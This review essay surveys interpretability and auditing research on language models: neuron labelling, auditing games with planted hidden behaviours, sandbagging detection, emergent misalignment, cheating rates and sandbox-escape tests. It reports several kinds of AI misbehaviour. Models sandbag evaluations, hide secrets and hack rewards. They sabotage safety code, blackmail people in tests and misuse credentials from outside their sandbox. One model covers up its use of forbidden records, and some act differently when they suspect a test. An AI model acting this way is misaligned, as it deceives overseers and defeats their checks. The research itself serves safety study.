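The substitute may be unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's own units describe its calculations as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and they traced circuits directly through the units. Their results left open whether people could understand those units.

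### Two counts of readable units

OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes using GPT-4 to write an explanation for every unit in GPT-2 XL, an earlier and much weaker language model. GPT-4 looked at passages that activated a unit and wrote a short explanation. It then guessed from the explanation alone how active the unit would be on each word, and a program compared the guesses with the real activations. A little over 1,000 of the 307,200 units, about one in 300, received an explanation that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

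By its most generous measure, the OpenAI project explained 1.7% of the network, according to *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata. He had started the project, but by then he worked at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and no longer believed the explanation that he and Olah had helped to popularise.

Cammarata had gone back to the cat-and-car unit to look for a single thing it might detect. A cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both contain a V shape. The unit also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that on 30 October he revised the essay to make clear that the unit does detect cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common.

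He also rejects the original interpretation of the circuit that first led him and Olah to propose superposition. In that circuit, a car detector seemed to spread its information across several dog units, from which later units could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later unit uses that combination. He attributes most of what remains hard to interpret in Inception v1 to its design. When he retrained it with newer design features but the same size and data, 99 to 100% of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. Smaller versions did not mix unrelated things either. For example, they had one unit for all cars, while larger versions had separate units for different kinds of car.

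Cammarata's alternative to superposition is that a unit grows offshoots during training, each related to something it already detects. One language-model unit began by detecting the letters "iy", then also detected "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished unit might think the mixture was arbitrary.

For language models, the essay's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model. Its units can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts each direction separately as a "pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he also went back to GPT-2 XL and judged, with the help of modern AI tools, that about 70% of a random sample of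 500 units have one main meaning. A random sample of that size is usually accurate to within about 4 percentage points, so chance in the sampling cannot explain the difference from 1.7%.

The definition of "one main meaning" could explain some of it. Cammarata's team used an automated tool to judge the contexts in which a unit was active, and he examined smaller sets more closely. He admits that the results depend on how strong an activation must be to count. One unit is strongly active for the Titanic and weakly active for other voyages and for steam engines, so it has one meaning if the judge counts only strong activations and several related meanings if it also counts weak ones. The tool also mistook some related activations for unrelated ones. Some of the Titanic unit's activations seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at earlier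 words.

### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

Nanda has a point, because with enough imagination a person can find something in common between almost any two things. An explanation is worth more if it also rules things out. "V shapes" leads people to expect a response to bullet trains, which "cats and cars" does not, and it would be wrong if the unit responded to wheels. So Cammarata has an explanation of this unit that people can check and use to predict activations they have not seen, whether or not everyone agrees that a V shape is a single meaning.

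The following month, his colleagues at Goodfire applied tests of this kind to many units of another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in the technical paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). AI agents experimented on units and wrote a description of each. From a description, a second AI model could, with 95% accuracy, distinguish passages that would activate the unit from random text. When the team removed units and replaced them with activations guessed from the descriptions, this repaired 73% of the damage that an ideal replacement could repair. Texts written from the descriptions activated the units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word pieces.

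The 95% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a description can be too broad and still score well. If a unit responds only to Colorado but its description says "American states", the description would do very well on random text, which rarely mentions any state, and still be wrong about Utah. The 73% is better evidence because it depends on how active the unit is at each word, though it applies only to passages in which the unit is strongly active. Tigges and colleagues make a more modest claim than the essay's title suggests. They accept that some units are truly polysemantic, and say that a typical unit has a few functions that a short description can cover.

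A unit can also respond to unrelated things and still have a single effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what units contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One unit in a Llama model is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel, and its effect is to make the word "John" more likely. An earlier automated description of the unit, based on what activates it, does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

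These results make it likely that the units of language models are much easier to label than researchers believed in 2023, but nobody knows by how much. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected reactions to the essay in *I Can See Everything*, notes that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. They are for different models and come from different tests. OpenAI tested whether an explanation could predict a unit's activations, while Cammarata's audit checked whether the activations had a common theme. The 70% figure is for the same model as the 1.7%, so the remaining explanations for that difference are better tools and the looser test.

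### From labelled parts to behaviour

Some readers took the essay to mean much more. One OpenAI employee wrote that it might go down as a major moment in scientific history and that alignment could become a normal science. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, was more careful. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he compared neural networks to steam engines, which people used long before thermodynamics explained them. He added that Cammarata might be right about his breakthrough but wrong about what it means.

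Others thought it changed little. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% may both be roughly right, because knowing what each unit detects is different from knowing what the network does. For example, the units in the original and altered versions of the textbook network have the same labels, but the two versions do different jobs because one weight differs.

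The connections in a large model are far harder to follow. Hindustan Times reports an example from Nanda in which a unit for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a unit for socks. Nobody would guess this from the two labels, and even a million units make about 500 billion pairs to check. The forum post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* also questions whether any catalogue of features, however large, would completely describe a model.

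Cammarata expects the size of models to help. He argues that each unit's explanation has to fit with those of the units connected to it, so the work gets easier as researchers explain more units, as with a jigsaw puzzle. He thinks explaining the whole network may even be easier than looking for one vague thing such as deception, which may consist of many smaller parts. This is plausible, but he calls the idea that it might be most of what people need "highly speculative".

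The number of units involved is a practical obstacle. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of unit activations and found that the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models and counted how many units each one needed. Larger models needed more units, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each word or piece of a word rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Reading labels for 286,000 units at one per second would take more than three days.

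inneratom-ai also questions how far the 92.2% figure applies to other models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sends each word to a few of its many groups of units, and one further group is always active. Tigges and colleagues left that group alone. If it is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active units under their rule, and not 7.8%.

A small rise in average error can also hide a large change in rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one text out of 100,000, the units responsible could be among those that researchers switched off, and the average error would barely change. Traced circuits leave out even more, which makes them short enough to read but increases the risk of missing something.

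A direct test of human understanding would be to give people the labels and connections for a model and ask them to predict its answers to new prompts. If they did better than people who had seen only its earlier answers, the labels and connections would have added to their understanding. The Goodfire and OpenAI scores measure only how well a description predicts the activity of one unit. But partial explanations can be useful before anyone passes the prediction test. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that single units can detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a program trained on labelled examples, and that they help auditors find hidden behaviours in models.

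## Whether looking inside finds more than testing from outside

To measure how much access to a model's internals helps an auditor, researchers have to know in advance what the auditor should find. They therefore train a behaviour into a model and ask an auditor who doesn't know about it to find it. They call such a model a model organism, a term from biology, where scientists study flies and mice partly to learn about people.

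### An investigator with different tools

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or made-up documents describing it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method, which makes four versions of each behaviour.

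An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and another AI judged whether any was right. The team ran the investigator 16 times for each model and tool. With plain conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using internals. It has the model continue raw text instead of answering a user, which can bring out things the model leaves out of its answers. A helper model writes many different openings, and the investigator gets all the results. The gain depended on the helper, since the investigator did no better than with plain conversation when it had to write the openings itself. All these figures are generous, because an auditor with ten suspicions about a real model would still have to find out which one is right.

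Sheshadri's team tested five tools that it calls white-box because they read or change a model's activations. One is a sparse autoencoder. Another, the logit lens, shows which word the model would predict next if its calculation stopped at a middle layer. A third, the activation oracle, is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. The other two, both steering tools, add a pattern to the activations to make the model more honest or more likely to confess. The tools' average effect depended on how the team had trained the models.

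| How the team planted the behaviour | Training against admitting it | Average effect of the five white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Example conversations | Milder | Almost none, about 34% either way |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Example conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

The tools' results also differed in ways the average does not show. The activation oracle and steering towards confession did best, and each beat plain conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The autoencoder and the logit lens added little on any group of models. Steering towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%.

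The text-only tool's results were also uneven. It succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained with documents, probably because continuing a text resembles the way those models learned their behaviour. Since the four groups are the same size, its success rate on models trained with conversations works out at about 31%. On the models that combined conversations with the stronger training, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which of the four groups is most like a future model that hides something nobody planted.

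### Evidence that investigators did not use

White-box tools sometimes helped. Using plain conversation, the investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, the investigator saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the bias in 8 runs. The success rate rose to 14 runs with the activation oracle and 15 with two of the text-only tools.

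Even when a tool shows the right evidence, the investigator can still fail, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the investigator ignores the tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could have asked a model to continue raw text without a helper, it never tried. Other tools mislead it. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator spent its time on those.

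An investigator can have good evidence and still miss the right explanation. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its program. The autoencoder showed features for the format of programming contests, a strong hint, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and did not look for this kind of cheating. The right explanation is easy to check once someone has thought of it, but thinking of it is harder because there are so many possibilities.

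Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as investigators improve. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger one might have acted on the hint about programming contests.

### Models that underperform on tests

Companies test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and the results would be misleading if a model sandbagged, meaning it performed worse than it could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with partners. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on some tests. It could restore their full performance at any time, so it knew their true abilities.

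The other team, the auditors, had to say which models were underperforming. They had 160 working hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine activations, then another 80 hours when they could also train the models. The table gives the probability they assigned to each model underperforming.

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
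| Cedar | Underperforms on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Underperforms on hacking tests | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

The auditors were right about one model of five without training and two with it. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. The percentages probably overstate how sure the auditors were, because to win they had to put underperforming models at 90% or more and the others at 50% or less. Still, after the first round they wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy.

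Cedar's activations had contained evidence of the truth. The auditors had trained probes, small programs that distinguish a model's activations during honest statements from those during dishonest ones, and Cedar's scores were high on many tests. But the probes also gave false alarms on other models and did not work on Oak. The auditors could not tell when to trust the probes, so they mostly relied on what the models wrote.

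The auditors put more trust in the evidence they got from training. They trained each model on a stronger model's correct answer to a single test question, then measured how much the trained model's score on the whole test improved. Cedar's scores rose sharply. The auditors ran out of time before they could try this on the hacking tests, and they lowered their suspicion of Oak. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that one correct example would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points. That is more than Oak had been holding back, since restoring its normal performance raised the score by only 13 points.

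One correct example of the same kind of task restored full performance in both underperforming models. But models that were not holding back sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and a smaller model that the auditors knew to be innocent gained 10 on some reasoning tasks. A higher score can therefore mean either that the model was holding back or that it learned from the example.

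A developer who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't have to tell these apart. She can train every model on a correct example and test it afterwards, which Taylor and colleagues recommend for now. She would not have a correct example for a task that nobody can yet do, though. Training on other tasks helped with Cedar but not with Oak, which underperformed on only one kind of test. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models deliberately made to underperform may be easier to restore than models that come to underperform on their own. They could not estimate error rates because they had only one team of auditors and ten models, including those in a practice round.

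### Secrets that models deny knowing

An auditor may also want to uncover information that a model has learned but won't reveal. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained some models to answer every user as a woman, or every user as a man, while denying that they knew the user's gender. Other models gave hints about a secret word, or followed an encoded instruction without revealing it. A smaller AI model then had to guess the secret from a single exchange.

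When the exchange was an ordinary conversation, autoencoder features or words picked out by the logit lens from the model's activations usually improved the auditor's guess. To check that this help came from the planted secret, the team also read the activations of the same models before the secret training. This information gave the auditor almost no help and sometimes misled it.

For direct questions, such as asking for the secret outright, a text-only method worked much better. The auditor wrote the start of the model's reply, for instance "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. This uncovered the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. Reading activations also helped in those two cases, but less. Almost nothing uncovered the secret word.

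Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a question without using the secret, just as a person can decline to give her bank PIN without recalling it. The activations during such a refusal often contain no trace of the secret. The secret is still in the weights, but nobody knows how to read it there, so even an auditor with full read access has to get the model to use it.

### Training a model to describe itself

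In the sandbagging game, the auditors drew their conclusions from how training changed the model's performance. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to report on themselves. They planted a known behaviour in each of hundreds of versions of one language model and trained a single add-on, a small set of changes to the weights, that makes every version describe its own behaviour. They then attached this add-on to models it had not been trained on.

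With it, the AuditBench investigator succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 44% for the best white-box tool. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the best of the other tools, but Sheshadri's team reports 58.0% for its best text-only tool, so the lead over testing from outside may be only one percentage point.

The add-on also had trouble revealing the causes of a model's behavior. One model had been trained to exploit the mistakes of a reward model, the network that predicts which answers people prefer. It added chocolate to recipes, for example, because it had learned that reward models score this highly. With the add-on, it admitted 16 of its 52 habits, up from 2, but it never said that they all came from trying to score well.

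Shenoy and colleagues also applied the add-on to Cedar and Oak. The two models described some kind of underperformance in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not underperform. If those rates held for other models, a single such answer would only about double the odds that a model was underperforming.

In these experiments, training a model helped more than reading its activations, which fits Belrose and Pope's argument about gradient descent. An auditor who trains a model can check whether a score goes up instead of having to interpret activations. Other ways of changing a model did not always work as well, and steering it towards honesty was the worst tool in AuditBench. Training also did not clearly beat testing from outside, and in the sandbagging game it added only one correct answer.

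The best counter-example comes from Anthropic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to describe a model's activations in ordinary prose and a second to rebuild the activations from that description. The more closely the rebuilt activations match the originals, the more information the description must contain. The researchers gave this tool to an AI investigator studying another model that exploits reward models.

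Investigators had to find the reason behind the model's odd habits. They had previously done this reliably only when they could search the model's training data or use an autoencoder trained on it. With prose descriptions of the model's activations, they could do it without the data. In a typical success, an investigator got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and read the descriptions, which called the habit a known bias of reward models. A sparse autoencoder showed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the reason for the habit.

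This is a success for reading a model's internals, though on only one model with planted habits, and the descriptions did not help the investigator find many more of those habits. The descriptions also include invented details. For example, if a text mentions a royal dynasty, the description may name a king who does not appear in the text. When the investigator could search only the training data containing the made-up documents about reward models, it did well with the search alone, and the descriptions added nothing.

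### How planting distorts the test

Planting a behaviour in a model can change how well a tool seems to detect it. In an early draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained two kinds of secret-keeping model on little besides the secret. This biased the activations towards the secret and made white-box tools look unrealistically good at finding the secret word. For the final version, they mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations.

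Test models can also make a tool for looking inside seem worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) took 80 published models that followed a hidden rule, such as one for deciding whether to buy a car, and planted the same rules again with a different training method. The published models had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation, and the retrained ones recovered much of it. The logit lens got better at revealing the rule, and it improved most in the models that regained the most general ability. A tool that fails on a damaged model might therefore work on an intact one.

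Shenoy and colleagues tested how well their add-on handles behaviours that a model has had all along. They planted two behaviours in a model before making the many versions on which they trained the add-on. The model then described these behaviours in 8% and 10% of its answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers planted them afterwards. The add-on may be worse at finding behaviours already in a model than recently added ones, and unplanned behaviours can be of either kind.

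Testing a method on planted behaviours can show that it fails, since a method that misses one will probably miss others like it. Success is weaker evidence that the method works, because a behaviour added in a short round of extra training may be stored more simply than one that developed throughout training.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools on behaviours that models had picked up by themselves. When a user asked Google's Gemma to explain a program, 26 of its 30 answers gave the range of whole numbers produced by one line as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the program's two settings from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

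An AI predictor then read thousands of words of such conversations and predicted whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. This is close to the test of human understanding, with an AI in place of the person. Some predictors could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or the prose descriptions from Anthropic's tool, all of which had helped investigators find planted behaviours.

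None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held for two models under study and for predictors from three companies, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to find better ways of using the tools. A weak investigator might explain part of the gap in AuditBench, but is therefore unlikely to explain this result. The tools' output usually included both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never linked them as cause and effect. The prose descriptions did so in 0.6% of the cases where the edit had an effect. Barez and colleagues likewise call it an open challenge to make such tools clearly useful to AI investigators.

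Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The models became considerably better at this, including on kinds of conversation they had not trained on.

The predictors could see the whole conversation, so the test reveals little about what a model represents but does not write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found one such case while auditing Claude Opus 4.6. In 10 of 16 evaluations, their descriptions mentioned in more than 5% of transcripts that the model was being tested, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote this. Nobody can directly check what the model represented, but these mentions became less frequent when researchers made the tests more realistic, and more frequent when they strengthened the model's representation of being tested.

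Reading the descriptions also helped the researchers explain a fault they already knew about. An early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

Training can also reveal unplanned behaviours that ordinary tests miss. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on examples of a suspected behaviour but let training change only a small random share of the adjustable weights. Small changes should be enough to make the behaviour general only if the model already has it in some situations.

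Kane's team tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it cannot run. Their own test prompts did not trigger these claims, and other researchers had found them only with a large automated search. Training 5% of the adjustable weights taught the model to make such claims 64% as strongly as training all of them did. For angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which the search had not found in this model, the figure was 0%. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from their base model.

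Kane and colleagues do not know how often their method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour, and they have not compared it with other tools in a realistic audit. The difference also disappears if training changes too many or too few of the weights. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) also change a model to learn about a motive that nobody planted, training contrasting beliefs into it to measure how much it seeks reward.

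Looking inside a model and testing it from outside both require someone to suspect the behaviour first. In September 2026, after incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not revealed how misaligned its models were. It has since added tests for the behaviours it found.

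## What training and deployment show about control

A company that finds an unwanted behaviour in its model can try to train the behaviour away, because it can change every weight. This gives the company reliable control only if the training changes what the company wants to change and little else.

### Training on one thing and changing another

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 short exchanges about programming. In each one, a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The team then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions the team had picked out, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a larger set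 of questions fixed beforehand, the further-trained model's rate was 6%. The team called the effect emergent misalignment.

When the user in the examples asked for the same code for a computer security class, the trained model answered other questions normally, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the misalignment. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only if a certain phrase appeared in the request. It then gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present and almost never when it was absent, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

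A toy calculation shows how training on one task can affect another. Suppose the harm in a model's code is s + c and the harm in its conversation is s + t, where s, c and t are weights that start at 0. The model is then trained on code until s + c is 1. Because the error has the same slope for s as for c, gradient descent raises both equally, to 0.5 each. The harm in conversation is now 0.5 too, although no training example contained a conversation. Setting c to 1 and leaving s at 0 would have fitted the examples just as well and left conversation harmless. Anyone with write access could choose that solution if she knew which weight was which.

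Researchers do not know whether large models work like this. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to reach a better solution by varying the pace of training. They found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. They also found that a model's activations on the test questions, recorded before the narrow training, could help predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. This suggests that the side effects depend partly on what the model had already learned.

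According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers have supported each of several competing explanations with different models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet test the explanations against one another. The side effects also differ. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things directly.

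### Undoing the damage

Researchers can often reverse emergent misalignment with further fine-tuning, the same method that caused it. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to bring its rate of misaligned responses back to zero. They also used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that became more active in misaligned models, and linked it to morally dubious characters in the training text.

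Changing activations has worked less well than further training. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Training it on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. The researchers then used two methods to add a pattern for honesty, taken from the original model's activations, and the rate fell to 24.2% with one and 20.8% with the other. On a separate test of honesty, the steered model did better than the original had before the harmful training, but at least half of the misaligned answers remained.

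Developers can also try to prevent the side effects. In November 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also became misaligned in other ways. In 12% of tests it tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. After ordinary safety training, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved as an agent, when it carried out tasks by itself. When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but its wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%.

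The toy model suggests why this technique, called inoculation prompting, might work. If the instruction already supplies 0.8 of the harm in the code, training has to add only 0.2, so s rises to 0.1 instead of 0.5. Once the developer removes the instruction, the harm in conversation is 0.1.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists emergent misalignment among the ways the company could accidentally produce a misaligned model. Anthropic's main defence is to check training tasks in advance for loopholes that reward cheating, and it says it uses inoculation prompting as a backup. The checks found many loopholes but missed some, so the company still trained the model on some faulty tasks. Anthropic also believes that the tendency of some Claude models to blackmail people in tests came from the first stage of training on text, and that later training had not suppressed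 it enough.

These experiments refute the claim that training changes only what developers intend. The optimists' second premise is narrower, since it concerns hidden plans that do not help performance, and the ease of the repairs supports their case. But someone had to notice the misalignment before repairing it, and the model with the trigger phrase shows how training itself could make noticing it difficult.

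### Same access, different results

Full read and write access to a model isn't enough to make it follow the rules. Every developer has that access to its own models, yet some models cheat far more often than others. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker for comparing models. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat by exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

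The worst rate is almost 80 times the best. A developer with a high rate may have spent less effort on the problem or not noticed it, so the rate does not show that the developer could not fix it. But write access alone evidently did not. According to the Gray Swan report quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, models often learn to cheat in training, when a check rewards them for passing but cannot detect whether they did the task. Marks had a similar fear about models that learn to disguise failure.

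Gray Swan recommends aiming for a cheating rate very close to zero because agents have many chances to cheat each day. With 50 chances a day, an agent would cheat about once every two or three days at Astra's rate and about 31 times a day at Gemini 3.8 Flash's.

The tracker shows a similar spread for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that such attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Google made both the model that best resisted these attacks and the one that cheated most in the published figures.

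A model's measured cheating rate depends heavily on the test. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published its own measure of cheating, CheatBench, in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The next best model cheated at a rate of 39%, Gemini at 75% and Grok at 78%. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's makers, told IT Brew that developers may be accidentally training models to hide from monitors, because evading the monitor can be the most efficient way to earn the reward. He said plain instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating.

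### Fewer escapes from the sandbox

The best recent evidence for the optimists comes from Anthropic's tests of sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakens a sandbox, leaves something useful outside it, and gives the model a routine task. In most scenarios, the model can finish the task only by leaving the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of more than 1,800 scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

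Anthropic's researchers also published a stricter count from Siren, a set of about 1,700 scenarios. The count includes only uses that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports these figures.

| Model | Used something from outside | Misused it, by the stricter count |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
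| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |

The rate fell to about a twelfth of its earlier level in the five months between Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 in June 2026 and its release of Mythos 5.2 in November. No employer could change a workforce that much in five months. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that the newer models still looked outside, or tried to, in a fifth to a third of scenarios. However, they were much less likely to misuse what they found.

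Anthropic credits part of the improvement to training that discourages models from crossing boundaries, but says this does not explain the result of Mythos 5.2, according to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026). This fits Pope's argument that people can control a system through training without understanding it. It also means Anthropic can't be sure the next model will improve for the same reason.

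Some of the most effective measures did not change the model's weights. Anthropic described the sandbox in the model's instructions and added six rules, including one to stop and report when a task needs access that the model lacks. Clubic reports that models then left the sandbox 68 to 96% less often. The newest models still left in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, while Mythos 5 did so in nearly a quarter. An employer can give a new employee the same kind of written rules, so this reduction did not require more access to the model than people have to each other.

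Models might also behave better because they suspect a test. Clubic reports that the four newest models, including Haiku 5.5, raised this possibility in 43 to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for Mythos 5 and 5.1. But voiced suspicion can't explain the whole fall in misuse. If it always prevented misuse, Mythos 5 must have misused things in at least 36% of the scenarios where it voiced none, which were at most 71% of the total. Sonnet 5.5 voiced none in 33% of scenarios, so at the same rate it would have misused things in about 12% of all scenarios, far more than it did. Unwritten suspicion could still have had an effect, but researchers have to examine activations to look for it.

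### What activations showed that the text did not

Anthropic does this in what its system cards call white-box analyses. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers audits in which an AI investigator puts the model into invented situations. The company removed the audits that openly mentioned a test, then used its tool for describing activations in prose to look for signs that the model recognised a test in the rest. Of the model's turns in the remaining conversations, 83.0% showed no such sign, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness, which the model's text mostly did not mention. No unspoken awareness appeared in 71.3% of the conversations.

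For comparison, Anthropic looked at 465 records of real programming work by its staff, with about 2,700 turns. Seven turns, or 0.3%, showed unspoken awareness of a test, and the model mentioned a test in none of them. The tool therefore probably doesn't find suspicion everywhere, though ordinary programming is much less dramatic than the audits.

The researchers then weakened the patterns for awareness of being tested in an early version of the model. Its misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly by helping people with harmful requests, but remained lower than that of two older Claude models whose activations were unchanged. Awareness of tests had therefore made the model look somewhat better than it was, but it still behaved better than the older models without that awareness at full strength.

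The analyses also help to distinguish a mistake from something closer to deceit. In one case, Mythos Preview had orders not to read certain records. It saw the answer to its task in them, submitted that answer without admitting where it came from, and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. The model's written reasoning already showed the cover-up. Its activations indicated that the original search was probably an accident, because the features for cheating became active only after the answer appeared.

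In another case, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 was asked about a missing picture and described it in detail. Anyone who knew the picture was missing could see that the answer was false, but nothing in the text suggested more than an error. The prose descriptions of the model's activations, however, repeatedly mentioned fabrication. Elsewhere the model gave up an exhaustive search after one attempt, and the descriptions mentioned a word budget about to run out, although the model had used almost none of it.

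Because the descriptions can contain invented details, Anthropic also measured Mythos 5's awareness of tests with probes and by asking the model afterwards how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All three methods showed more awareness in the audits than in real work, but they agreed only weakly. Either they measure different things or some are poor measurements.

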